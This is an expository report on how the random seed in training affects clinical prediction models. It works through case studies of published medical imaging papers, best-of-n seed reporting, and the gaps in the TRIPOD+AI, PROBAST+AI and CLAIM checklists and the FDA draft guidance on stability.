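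The Stanford team simulated 500 hospital days to see how much of the expected benefit would remain despite staff shortages and early discharges. They found that following up half of the discharged patients as outpatients would deliver 75% of the expected benefit. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for the benefit that remains under such limits. One of its examples is a hypothetical model for admission to an intensive care unit with only three free beds.

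Another combination sets the threshold according to the workload. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* describes models for end-of-life care whose risk threshold depends on how many alerts the hospital wants. The software still compares each patient's estimate with a fixed number, but that number was chosen for one version of the model. If a retrained version gives generally higher estimates, the old threshold will produce more alerts than the staff can handle. The hospital then has to raise the threshold, and a patient whose estimate has not changed may no longer trigger an alert.

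## What published performance figures leave out

A hospital considering a model usually starts with the published paper, which gives an AUC or an accuracy, often with a range. The range may be a confidence interval, a standard deviation over seeds, or the spread over cross-validation folds. These measure different things, though papers may report any of them with a ± sign. None of them gives the spread of one patient's risk estimates or that patient's flip rate.

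### Three ranges that look alike

Write $A(f, T)$ for the AUC that a model $f$ achieves on a set of test patients $T$.

A confidence interval for the AUC usually describes how $A(f, T)$ would vary with other test patients while $f$ stays fixed. A common method is to bootstrap the test patients, recalculate the AUC on each of 2,000 samples and take the middle 95% of the results. Unlike Riley and Collins's procedure, this method doesn't involve retraining the model. With a million test patients the interval would almost vanish, but each patient's estimate would depend on the seed as much as before.

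With $T$ fixed, the standard deviation over seeds measures how much the AUC varies from seed to seed. It indicates where the AUC of another training run might fall on the same test patients.

In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the patients into five groups, or folds, trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test set. The training patients, the test patients and usually the random draws all change from one fold to the next, so the spread in results across folds can't be traced to any one of them. The spread is also a flawed measure of sampling variation. Any two training sets share three quarters of their patients, which makes the models more alike than models from separate samples would be, and each test fold holds only a fifth of the patients, which makes the results noisier.

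| Range | Training patients | Seed | Test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for one model | Fixed | Fixed | Vary |
| Standard deviation over seeds | Fixed | Varies | Fixed |
| Spread over folds | Vary | Usually varies | Vary |

Sampling noise from small test folds can account for all the variation in a model's reported accuracy across folds. In *BrainFusionNet*, Chidambaram and Venugopal (2026) trained a network to classify brain MRI images as one of three tumour types or no tumour. They report a mean accuracy of 98.92% over five folds, with a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points. Each fold had about 1,120 test images. At that accuracy, chance differences in which images land in each fold should alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The small spread is therefore compatible with a stable model but provides little evidence of stability.

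### The same AUC for different patients

In the following invented example, two training runs give risk estimates for four patients.

| Patient | Has the disease | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | Yes | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | No | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | No | 10% | 10% |

Each run puts three of the four pairs of sick and healthy patients in the right order, so both have an AUC of 0.75. The standard deviation of the AUC over the two seeds is zero, and the confidence intervals are identical. Yet the first patient's predicted risk drops from 90% in the first run to 30% in the second. A single round of cross-validation couldn't reveal this, because each patient is in only one test fold and so gets only one estimate.

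Accuracy has the same blind spot. Suppose two runs of a yes-or-no classifier make $e_1$ and $e_2$ mistakes, and both are wrong on the same $b$ cases. The number of cases on which they disagree is

$$d = e_1 + e_2 - 2b$$

A paper that reports only accuracies doesn't show how many test cases two runs of a model classified differently, and that number can vary widely even when the accuracies match. In *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, Lee, Gual-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Two of their runs had the same accuracy, 89.5%, with 44 mistakes each on 420 test images. Based on the published figures, those runs could have disagreed on as few as two images or as many as 88, which is 21% of the test set.

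### Reporting the best of five runs

Lee and colleagues trained their network five times. These are the results on the same test images, with a decision threshold of 0.5.

| Seed | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 0.961 | 88.2% | 92.2% |
| 416 | 0.946 | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| 42 | 0.929 | 80.3% | 92.9% |
| 2024 | 0.918 | 79.6% | 90.8% |
| 7 | 0.916 | 80.7% | 86.5% |

The mean AUC was 0.934 and the standard deviation 0.019. Lee and colleagues call the five AUCs "tightly concentrated", which is a generous description. Of the 279 images with a parasite, the run with seed 416 missed 32 and the run with seed 2024 missed 57. (A threshold tuned separately for each run might have narrowed that gap.)

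The paper's detailed results, including its confusion matrix and its maps of where the network looked, come from seed 69, the run with the highest test AUC. Picking the best run raises the reported figure even if no seed has any real advantage. If the AUCs of different runs follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $n$ runs is $\mu + c_n\sigma$, where

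$$c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For five runs, $c_n$ is about 1.16, so the expected best AUC is 0.934 + 1.16 × 0.019, or 0.956. The actual best was slightly higher, at 0.961. For 20 runs, $c_n$ is about 1.87, and the expected best rises to 0.970. The normal distribution is only an approximation, since an AUC can't exceed 1. A team that reports its best run can therefore raise its reported AUC by doing more runs, without improving the method.

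Lee and colleagues deserve credit for publishing all five results, labeling seed 69 as the maximum, and using the mean as their estimate of expected performance. Their abstract gives the mean before the best run. If they had trained the same five networks and published only the results for seed 69, readers could not have known that those results were the best of five.

The confidence interval would not have shown how much results vary between runs. For seed 69, the interval is 0.940 to 0.978, which excludes the results of three of the five runs and the five-run mean. The interval is still correct, because it describes how one fixed network would perform on other test images.

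By coincidence, half the width of that interval is also 0.019, so a reader might think that the paper gives the same uncertainty twice. But half the width of a 95% interval is about two standard errors. The standard error from the choice of test images is therefore about 0.0097, roughly half the standard deviation over seeds. A range for a new run on new images would have to include both:

$$1.96\sqrt{0.0097^2 + 0.019^2} \approx 0.042$$

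The bootstrap interval is more than twice as wide as the published one, but it is probably still too narrow because the bootstrap treated the 420 test images as independent. The images are quarters of 105 microscope fields from about five slides, and images from one slide resemble each other. All the slides were of mouse blood from a single laboratory, so even a corrected interval would not apply to patients in a clinic.

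Selecting a single seed also affected a comparison with earlier work. Lee and colleagues compare their network's results from seed 69 with those of a published random forest and report that the network did better on five of six measures, all except sensitivity. Averaged over five seeds, the network did better only on precision and specificity, and its mean AUC of 0.934 was below the random forest's 0.942. The comparison was already loose because the random forest classified individual candidate parasites, while the network classified quarter-images.

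Someone who plans to train the network again should expect an AUC of about 0.934. Someone who receives the seed 69 network should probably expect between 0.934 and 0.961 on similar images, since part of its lead may be real and part may be luck with these test images. Developers can get a fair estimate for the run they choose by choosing it on validation images and using the test images only afterwards, although Lockfisch and colleagues found that validation accuracy was a poor guide to which copy would do best.

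The standard deviation over seeds also helps in judging smaller claims. With seed 42, the network had an AUC of 0.929, and a simpler version without its main design feature had 0.917. Two independent runs of the same network would typically differ by more than this gap of 0.012, because the standard deviation of a difference between runs is $\sqrt{2}$ × 0.019, or 0.027. Lee and colleagues make much the same comparison and describe the benefit as small, but one pair of runs can't really establish that there is one.

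### A winner that changed with the seed

Rerunning an experiment can change which method looks best. Alalwany and Alsharif (2026) compared ways of outlining breast tumours on MRI scans from a centre whose scans were not used in the original training. The simplest method used a network trained on scans from three other centres, unchanged. Another fine-tuned that network on five labelled cases from the new centre. A "teacher–student" method also learned from an existing network's confident outlines of unlabelled scans. Their own method, AdaSwitch3D, chose between the fine-tuned and teacher–student networks for each patient.

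Each method's score was its Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the computer's outline and an expert's, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The whole experiment was repeated with five random seeds.

| Method | Mean Dice over five seeds | Dice with seed 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 0.325 | 0.334 |
| Fine-tuned on five cases | 0.353 | 0.297 |
| Teacher–student | 0.372 | 0.325 |
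| AdaSwitch3D | 0.377 | 0.305 |

AdaSwitch3D came first among these four methods with four of the five seeds. With seed 123, the unchanged network beat all three alternatives, so a team that ran only that seed might have concluded that adapting the network harms performance. A team that ran only seed 2026 would have reported a Dice of 0.450 for AdaSwitch3D instead of 0.305.

In Alalwany and Alsharif's study, "seed" has a broader meaning than it does elsewhere. Each new seed also selected different labelled cases, validation patients and test patients, so the variation combines seed sensitivity with sampling variation and differences in how difficult the test patients were. Alalwany and Alsharif acknowledge this and describe their results as the stability of the whole procedure. The study can't show how much the rankings would change if only the random choices in training changed.

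The usual "mean ± standard deviation" can mislead readers who are comparing methods. AdaSwitch3D scored higher than fine-tuning with every seed, but the two ranges overlap almost completely because the means differed by only 0.024, while the standard deviations over seeds were 0.057 for AdaSwitch3D and 0.052 for fine-tuning. An unlucky draw of patients tends to lower both scores together, so readers need to compare the methods within each seed. On that basis, AdaSwitch3D's lead over the teacher–student method averaged 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.016, and Alalwany and Alsharif rightly give this lead little weight.

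The variation also affected the workload. The software refers doubtful cases to a human reviewer, and the researchers set its threshold each time so that it would refer 20% of the validation patients. It referred between 24% and 56% of the test patients. A radiology department that planned its staffing around 20% could have had nearly three times as many cases to review as it expected.

Alalwany and Alsharif did not run significance tests across the five seeds, because the repetitions shared the same centres and some of the same patients. By contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi, 2026) tested for significance across seeds. It compared six models for detecting glaucoma in photographs of the retina, using four datasets and five seeds, and counted the result for each task and seed as a separate observation. One comparison between models produced a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.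 But five runs on the same photographs aren't independent experiments, and adding seeds would make such a p-value smaller without adding any patients. The leading model may well be better, but this p-value overstates the evidence for that.

Alhasson and colleagues call the variation between seeds "non-negligible" and show it in boxplots, but give no figures for it. Their results also show a larger problem that none of the three ranges covers. The best model's mean accuracy was 87% on photographs from the dataset it was trained on, but 57% on photographs from the other datasets.

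### A single run, and a rerun that didn't match

Many papers don't say whether the authors trained the model more than once. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) reports training each part of the system once, without fixing or recording the seeds. The main classifier was right on 96.6% of 1,000 test images, with a confidence interval from 95.3% to 97.6%. Alshamlan warns that each such figure describes "one experimental configuration and not a distribution over configurations".

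The study's main finding comes from a single training run. The classifier can withhold a prediction when it is unsure. It withheld 18 of 1,000, and 12 of those 18 were wrong. Another run might withhold different predictions, or a different number of them, and catch more or fewer of the errors. Nobody can compare a new run with the old one image by image, because the original per-image predictions no longer exist. The study has no evidence on whether the classifier is stable, and unlike most papers with a single run, it states this.

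Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026), in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, report something stranger. Their network sorts brain MRI slices into four stages, from no dementia to moderate dementia. The headline accuracy is 95.9%, from one run with seed 42, and the confidence interval runs from 94.7% to 97.1%. They then trained what should have been the same model with three seeds:

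| Run | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Headline run, seed 42 | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| Repeat, seed 42 | 52.1% | 27.0% |
| Repeat, seed 7 | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Repeat, seed 123 | 53.0% | 30.8% |

The accuracy range of 29% to 53% is not clear evidence of seed sensitivity. Seed 42 appears twice, with results 44 points apart, so something other than the seed must have changed. Hardware noise can make runs with the same seed diverge, but in Summers and Dinneen's image-classifier experiments the final accuracies were still nearly equal. A difference in the code, the settings or the choice of which saved version to test seems a much more likely cause.

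The repeat runs also appear to have failed to train. Half of the test slices show no dementia, so a program that always answered "no dementia" would have 50% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average share of correct answers across the classes, would be 25%, and the repeat with seed 42 reached only 27%. The spread among three failed runs is weak evidence of how much a working version of this network would vary.

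Deenadayalan and colleagues say they have not been able to reconcile the two sets of results, and they put an audit of the discrepancy first on their list of future work. Until someone explains it, the 95.9% is hard to rely on. The paper's comparisons between designs are also hard to rely on, because the unknown cause may have affected those runs too. In those comparisons, the full model scored 95.9% and seven alternatives scored between 52% and 71%. The narrow confidence interval did not reflect the discrepancy or the overlap between the test and training data. In a separate check, the researchers found that 91% of the test slices had a near-duplicate among the training slices, which probably inflated the headline accuracy.

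### Little variation in the overall figures

Some models give almost the same overall result each time they are trained. Chidambaram and Venugopal trained BrainFusionNet with five seeds, and its accuracy on 1,600 test images ranged from 99.75% to 99.87%, or two to four mistakes per run. Their headline figure of 99.81% came from seed 42, which gave the median result rather than the best.

Here the overall accuracy limits how often the answers can change between runs. Two runs with four mistakes each can differ on at most eight images, or 0.5% of the test set. The estimated probabilities could still vary a good deal without changing the answers, and the table of seeds doesn't report them.

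The test images may also have been unusually easy. They are single slices from a public collection without patient identifiers, so slices from one patient could be in both the training set and the test set. Chidambaram and Venugopal also tested the network on 800 slices from 19 other institutions, where it made 14 mistakes, but they used only one of the trained versions. D'Amour and colleagues found that versions with similar ordinary test results could perform differently on data from a new source, so results from all five seeds would have been more informative on the outside slices than on the original test set.

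The other reassuring result comes from heart transplantation. Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, converted five models that estimate the risk of death within a year into nomograms, charts on which a clinician adds up points for each patient characteristic. They wanted each nomogram to keep more than 90% of the original model's discrimination above chance. In terms of the AUC, this means

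$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{nomogram}} - 0.9\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{original}} - 0.05 > 0$$

For an original model with an AUC of 0.64, the nomogram needed an AUC above 0.626. A nomogram passed only if the entire 95% confidence interval for the difference between its AUC and the required AUC was above zero. The researchers repeated the conversion with three seeds, and each nomogram had the same pass-or-fail result every time.

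The five original models stayed fixed. The neural network, the random forest and the boosted trees each had one training run, and only the random steps in the conversion changed. The result shows that the conversion is repeatable, but not what would happen if someone retrained the neural network and then converted it. A pass-or-fail verdict is also coarse, because it can stay the same while the AUC shifts between seeds.

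### How many papers report any variation

These papers are illustrations and can't be used to estimate how common each practice is. They probably disclose more than the average paper, since readers can examine a paper's training runs only if it reports something about them. Alhasson and colleagues write that single-run evaluations remain common in glaucoma research, but they don't give a count.

In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than half of the papers did not assess variability in performance, and only one gave a confidence interval.

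The count covers one type of task at one conference, so it can't be generalized to models that estimate risk from hospital records. A paper could also be counted as assessing variability if it reported a standard deviation over test patients, even if the team never retrained its model. The share of papers that report repeated training runs is presumably smaller, and the share that report how much individual patients' results change between runs is likely smaller still.

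Christodoulou and colleagues also estimated the confidence intervals that the papers had left out. The median width was 0.03 on the Dice scale, three times the median gap between a paper's best and second-best methods. In more than 60% of the papers, the second-best method's mean score fell inside the best method's interval. Those intervals cover only the variation that comes from the choice of test patients. Retraining the models would add more, and in the *Trypanosoma cruzi* study the variation from retraining was about twice as large as the variation from test patients.

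## What the reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals commonly use reporting guidelines, which are agreed checklists of what a research paper must state, to keep papers from leaving out important details. The main one for clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024. An author can complete its checklist without mentioning the random seed, the number of training runs or how much individual patients' estimates vary. A longer companion document mentions stability, but its guidance applies only to authors who have already chosen to examine it.

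### How experts write a guideline, and who enforces it

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) describes how its checklist was developed. A steering group compiled 65 candidate items from the 2015 version, related guidelines and reviews of published studies. It then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate the candidates anonymously and see a summary of the group's ratings before the next round. The first round had 170 respondents and the second had 200, mostly statisticians, machine-learning researchers, clinicians and epidemiologists. An item went forward if at least 70% of respondents rated it desirable or essential, although the steering group also kept an item on patient involvement that had reached 69%. In July 2022, 28 people met online to discuss and vote on the 17 items that were new, reworded or unresolved. The final checklist has 27 items, some in several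 parts, for a total of 52 sub-items.

Researchers have to follow a reporting guideline only if a journal or funder requires it. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines, calls them recommendations in its record of the *TRIPOD + AI statement*, but notes that many journals require a completed checklist with each submission, showing the page or line that covers each item. In the statement, Collins and colleagues urge editors to enforce the checklist and funders to require it. They describe its contents as the minimum for good reporting but don't prescribe how to build a model, so a team that trained one network once can comply by describing that accurately.

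Many journals don't recommend the TRIPOD checklist. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, examined 53 studies that developed and tested models for COVID-19 patients. Only four appeared in journals whose instructions suggested TRIPOD. Sixteen of the 53 reported following it, and seven supplied a completed checklist.

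A completed checklist can make claims that the paper doesn't support. *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, from the European Society of Radiology, summarises a review of 118 papers that cited CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging. Twelve papers supplied a completed checklist, and 70 only mentioned some kind of adherence. The reviewers compared the completed checklists with the papers and found that an average of 81% of the claims were accurate.

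### Six items on the short checklist

When submitting to a journal, authors fill in the short checklist, which describes each sub-item in a sentence or two. Six of the sub-items relate to stability.

Under **item 12c, on model building**, authors should report the type of model, why they chose it, "all model building steps, including any hyperparameter tuning" (choosing the settings that control training), and how they tested the model on patients from the same population. Read literally, this requires a team that trained 20 networks with different random seeds and kept one to say so. But tuning is the only example given, and many authors wouldn't think of choosing a seed as a model building step.

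**12e, performance measures.** Authors report which measures and plots they used. The examples are discrimination (usually measured by the AUC), calibration and clinical utility. All three summarise results over many patients, so they don't show how much one patient's estimate varies.

Under item 18f, authors state whether and where the analysis code is available. Developers usually set the random seed in the code, so readers are most likely to find it there. But authors arguably satisfy the item even if they state that the code is unavailable. Published code may also contain only the seed for the final run, without any others the developer tried and discarded.

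Under item 22 (model specification), authors give enough detail for others to calculate predictions for new patients, such as a formula, a software object or access to an online service. A hospital can then test the released model on its own patients, but it can't learn from this what other training runs would have predicted.

Under item 23a, authors should report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. The item doesn't specify which source of variation the interval should cover, and the usual interval leaves out variation between training runs.

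**Item 26 (limitations)** gives as examples an unrepresentative sample, sample size, overfitting and missing data. An author could also admit here to having trained the model only once, as Alshamlan did, but nothing in the item suggests it.

None of the 52 sub-items refers to seeds, repeated training or variation in individual estimates. For studies that update an existing model, item 24 covers reporting the new version and its performance, but not how many patients' estimates changed or how many patients crossed the decision threshold.

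### What the expanded checklist adds

The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) explains each item in bullet points over 14 pages, and two of the bullets are about stability. Under item 12c, authors should describe "any methods (e.g., bootstrapping) used to examine model stability", whether in the choice of predictors, in performance or in individual predictions. Under item 23a, they should report "any examinations of model stability", such as how individual predictions vary across models built on bootstrap samples. Both bullets cite Riley and Collins.

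Because the guideline says "any", a team that never examined stability has nothing to report and can truthfully tick both items, whereas a team that built 200 bootstrap models and found that patients' estimates varied widely has to publish that finding. The guideline is still useful because it stops teams from hiding the results of checks they ran, but it requires more of careful teams and gives no team a reason to start checking.

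The bullet on individual uncertainty, under item 15, has the same form. If authors present intervals for individual patients' estimates, they should explain the calculation. The examples are the variance–covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain a regression's weights are, and conformal prediction, which sets the interval from the model's errors on other patients. Neither method shows how an estimate would change if the developer retrained the same network with a new seed, because the matrix describes sampling variation and conformal prediction normally treats the trained model as fixed.

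The expanded checklist doesn't mention randomness in training. A developer who follows its advice to bootstrap a neural network could keep one seed throughout or change it each time, and isn't prompted to report which. The bullets on code ask for software versions and, in some cases, hardware details. The hardware examples include the processor and memory but not the GPU, although two runs with the same seed can diverge on a GPU.

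Two other bullets would help a great deal if authors read them broadly. Under the first, authors who develop more than one model should give their criteria for choosing the one they put forward. Under the second, which is in item 22, they should give details on the availability of all the models. A team that counted each bootstrap version or training run as a model would have to explain how it picked the released one and say whether others could obtain the rest. Hospitals that obtained the bootstrap models could then calculate an interval for each patient. However, the checklist's example is a study that uses different model-building methods, so most authors will probably take "models" to mean, say, a regression and a random forest.

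Timing may explain why stability is only in the longer document. Riley and Collins both sat on the steering group, but their paper came out in a journal in 2023, after a vote in July 2022 had settled the items. The expanded checklist is dated February 2024, after the paper came out. The 2015 guideline came with a long article that explained every item with published examples. In January 2025, the EQUATOR Network's record still directed authors to that article because the TRIPOD+AI version wasn't ready. At that point, the TRIPOD+AI guidance on stability consisted of two bullet points and a reference.

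Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026) set out the plan for a further checklist, covering code, in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*. They intend to survey at least 200 people and then hold a consensus meeting. The checklist will cover matters such as which software the code depends on, its licence, and whether it is tested and reproducible. This could well lead more developers to publish their random seeds, though the checklist's main aim is reproducibility rather than stability.

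### PROBAST+AI and the model that is "developed only once"

A paper can thoroughly report a poor study, so reviewers use a separate tool to judge quality. The current version, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), has 16 questions about model development and 18 about model testing. Reviewers use the answers to rate concerns about quality, or the risk that the reported performance is biased, as low, high or unclear.

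No question mentions seeds, repeated training or unstable estimates. Some cover causes of instability, by checking whether the sample size was reasonable and whether the developer used methods to reduce overfitting. But Riley and Collins found that a model can meet the sample size criterion and still give unstable predictions for individuals.

In one question, developers are asked for evidence that they avoided data leakage, which happens when information passes between the development and testing of a model. Their answer could reveal that they picked a random seed for its test result. A developer who trains 20 networks with different random seeds and keeps the one with the highest test AUC has used the test patients to choose the model. A strict reviewer should object, but can do so only if the paper mentions the other 19 networks.

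Moons and colleagues write that "each model is developed only once" and compare this to the manufacture of a drug or device, which others can then test many times. This is true of a released model but less true of the procedure that produced it, which a developer can repeat with different results. The drug comparison also supports checking how much those results vary, since manufacturers make drugs in batches and have to show that the batches are alike.

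The same view of development affects how the tool treats uncertainty. Moons and colleagues separate bias from imprecision, which they attribute to testing a model on too few patients. They have no corresponding term for uncertainty that comes from training.

Reviewers who use PROBAST+AI find many other problems. *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis* reported high concerns about how developers built the model in 85.5% of the studies and a high risk of bias in testing in 89.9%, mainly because of missing data, possible overfitting and a lack of testing on outside data.

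### CLAIM no longer asks how many models

The *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* covers the training process in more detail than TRIPOD+AI. The current version (Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti et al., 2024) has 44 items.

Item 24 covers the model's starting weights. If they were random, authors should describe the distribution they came from. Reporting a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 would fully satisfy the item, but without the seed, nobody else could start from the same weights.

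Item 25 covers training details, such as the batch size, the dropout rate and the stopping rule. In the original 2020 checklist, the item also included the number of models trained. The 2024 version doesn't, and Tejani and colleagues don't list this among the changes they highlight, so it may have been dropped by accident when the checklist was rewritten.

The loss matters because of item 26, under which a paper should explain how the best model was selected "among all the models trained". The selection rule is much less useful without the number of candidates. If a team reports the run with the best test AUC, the expected boost from luck grows with the number of runs, so readers need that number to allow for it.

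Item 29 calls for the uncertainty of the performance figures, "such as with standard deviation and/or confidence intervals". Either measure satisfies the item, even if the paper doesn't state the source of the variation.

Item 30 comes closest to asking for repeated training. It tells authors to analyse how robust or sensitive the model is to "various assumptions or initial conditions". If initial conditions include the random starting weights, a full answer would require several runs with different seeds. Tejani and colleagues don't define the phrase, and an author could reasonably take it to mean something else, such as the quality of the input images. Still, the wording is stronger than TRIPOD+AI's, because it asks authors to do an analysis, not just to report one if they have done it. Authors may mark any item as not applicable, but the checklist encourages them to explain why.

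The next table compares the guidelines that deal with how a developer builds a model.

| | TRIPOD+AI, short checklist | TRIPOD+AI, expanded checklist | PROBAST+AI questions | CLAIM, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | No | No | No | No, only the distribution of random starting weights |
| Number of training runs | No | No | No | No, though the 2020 version asked for the number of models trained |
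| Rule for choosing the final model | Not named | Yes, if the study develops more than one model | Only through the question on data leakage | Yes |
| Spread of performance | Confidence intervals | Confidence intervals, plus any stability checks | No | Standard deviation or confidence interval, plus sensitivity to "initial conditions" |
| Variability of one patient's estimates | No | Only if the authors examined it | No | No |

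### Trials, diagnostic studies and language models

Other guidelines cover studies that begin with a finished model. DECIDE-AI, which is for the early evaluation of decision-support systems in clinics, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, according to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, a review of how well glaucoma researchers follow the guideline. CONSORT-AI is for reports of clinical trials. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, it adds 14 items to the standard trial checklist, including the algorithm version, the handling of input data and an analysis of errors.

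Clinical trials of a model largely don't address how many times the developer trained it, because they measure what happens to patients when clinicians use one particular version. The version number still matters because the developer may later retrain the model. The trial's results would then belong to the old version, and a hospital could only tell this if the trial report identified the version tested.

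STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. The topics it emphasises include the origin of the data, the labelling of cases, algorithm development, external evaluation and fairness, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. One team's statement of compliance shows how authors may interpret a request for transparency. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* describes a model for telling apart two liver cancers, based on 25 patients with each. The team writes that all its steps were reproducible, with "random seeds fixed" and the code archived. That supports the claim of reproducibility, but with only 50 patients, readers also need to know how the results would change with another seed. (The team did check robustness in other ways, with 1,000 bootstrap samples and by perturbing the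 data.)

Collins and colleagues developed TRIPOD+AI without considering large language models, which a separate guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, has covered since 2025. Under TRIPOD-LLM, authors should report the settings they used to generate text, including the seed and the temperature. This seed is relevant to the inconsistent answers that Yang and colleagues got from language models, though it is unrelated to training.

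NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a more direct requirement. Every paper must come with a checklist, which includes a question about whether the paper reports error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. The instructions tell authors to state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the split into training and test data or the random starting point. Adding that instruction to CLAIM's item 29 and TRIPOD+AI's item 23a would resolve their ambiguity. Authors may answer no to the NeurIPS question, and the error bars concern the overall result, so even a full answer wouldn't show how much one patient's estimate varies. But researchers who have published at NeurIPS have at least had to consider which source of variation a ± sign refers to, and TRIPOD+AI doesn't require them to do so.

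### Guidelines that don't ask and authors who don't answer

A paper may omit a confidence interval even though the guideline clearly lists it, and better enforcement by journals would help with this. A paper may also omit its number of training runs because no guideline lists it, and fixing that would first require a new checklist item.

There is good evidence that authors often leave out what the guidelines plainly call for. The TRIPOD+AI checklist for abstracts includes performance with confidence intervals. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, cites an assessment of abstracts from two 18-month periods. Fewer than one in five gave performance with confidence intervals, and the share didn't rise between the periods. The expanded checklist lists discrimination and calibration as the minimum performance measures. Of 75 studies in *Artificial Intelligence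 Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, 64 reported an AUC or equivalent, but only 38 reported calibration.

Imaging papers have similar gaps. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines earlier reviews that scored 421 studies against the checklist's 2020 version. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. At least half of the studies omitted the item on statistical significance and uncertainty. Studies published after the checklist complied with it more than earlier ones did, but compliance didn't keep rising.

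The item that then included the number of models trained was not among those that most studies missed. But the item also covered data augmentation and training settings, and the review counted partly reported items as reported, so a study could be counted as reporting the item without giving that number.

For stability itself, the most direct measurement comes from Partheniadis and colleagues. They scored the 22 machine-learning studies in their review against TRIPOD+AI.

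| TRIPOD+AI item | Studies that reported it in full |
|---|---|
| 12c, model building | 1 of 22 |
| 12e, performance measures | 0 of 22 |
| 18f, code | 7 of 22 |
| 22, model specification | 1 of 22 |
| 23a, performance results | 0 of 22 |
| 26, limitations | 19 of 22 |

The studies reportedly omitted variability in performance and evaluations based on the bootstrap. All 22 came out before TRIPOD+AI, so the zero for item 23a reflects what researchers reported without being prompted and isn't evidence that they ignored the new guideline.

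The scoring was also strict, since a study got credit for an item only if it covered every part that applied. Item 23a has six bullets in the expanded checklist, including stability, confidence intervals, subgroups and plots. If papers covered each bullet 80% of the time, independently of the others, only $0.8^6$, or 26%, would get credit for the item. The zero alone therefore can't show how many studies examined stability.

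*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies of cancer patients, found an average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60%, compared with 28% among the COVID-19 studies. It credited all 28 studies with reporting the model specification, whereas Partheniadis and colleagues credited one in 22. The two reviews covered different papers, but such a wide gap on one item suggests that the reviewers differed in how strictly they scored.

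A new scoring tool should make such results easier to compare. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, which de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues published online in December 2025, divides the guideline into 136 elements, with separate forms for studies that develop a model, test one or do both. The tool draws on the expanded checklist as well as the short one, so reviewers can look for details that the short one omits.

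Reviewers will still have to decide how to score a paper whose authors never examined stability. Under the rule Partheniadis and colleagues describe, an element that doesn't apply counts in the paper's favour. If reviewers read "any examinations of model stability" literally, a team that trained its model once and never checked its stability would get the same credit for that element as a team that published the spread of estimates for every patient.

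## What regulators and hospitals see before deployment

After publication, a clinical model may need approval from a regulator, a vendor of hospital record systems and a hospital committee before a clinician sees its estimates. Each receives different documents about the model. In late 2026, none of the main US or EU rules explicitly called for a maker to retrain its model and report how its estimates for patients changed, and several of the rules were under revision.

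The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled devices should submit. The draft includes a hypothetical neural network that reads heart tracings (ECGs) to screen for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall. In the example, the maker trained the model on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested it on 25,000 patients from five health systems. The model detected 84% of the cases and correctly ruled out the disease in 83% of the patients without it.

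The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it was one of the FDA's top priorities for the following 12 months. The final version will contain recommendations rather than requirements, but a maker who wants a smooth review has good reason to follow them.

### The training details that FDA reviewers receive

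The draft calls for more detail about training than the short TRIPOD+AI checklist does. The maker should describe the network's structure, the loss function, the optimization method, the training settings and any technique for preventing overfitting. It should also provide training loss curves and explain how it chose the decision threshold. The parts of the draft on model development and testing don't mention random seeds or call for the number of times the maker trained the model.

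According to the draft, the description should be detailed enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". The draft doesn't define "equivalent". Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers had equivalent accuracy, but pairs of them classified about one image in ten differently. A second Disease X network could match the first in sensitivity and specificity and still give many patients a different result.

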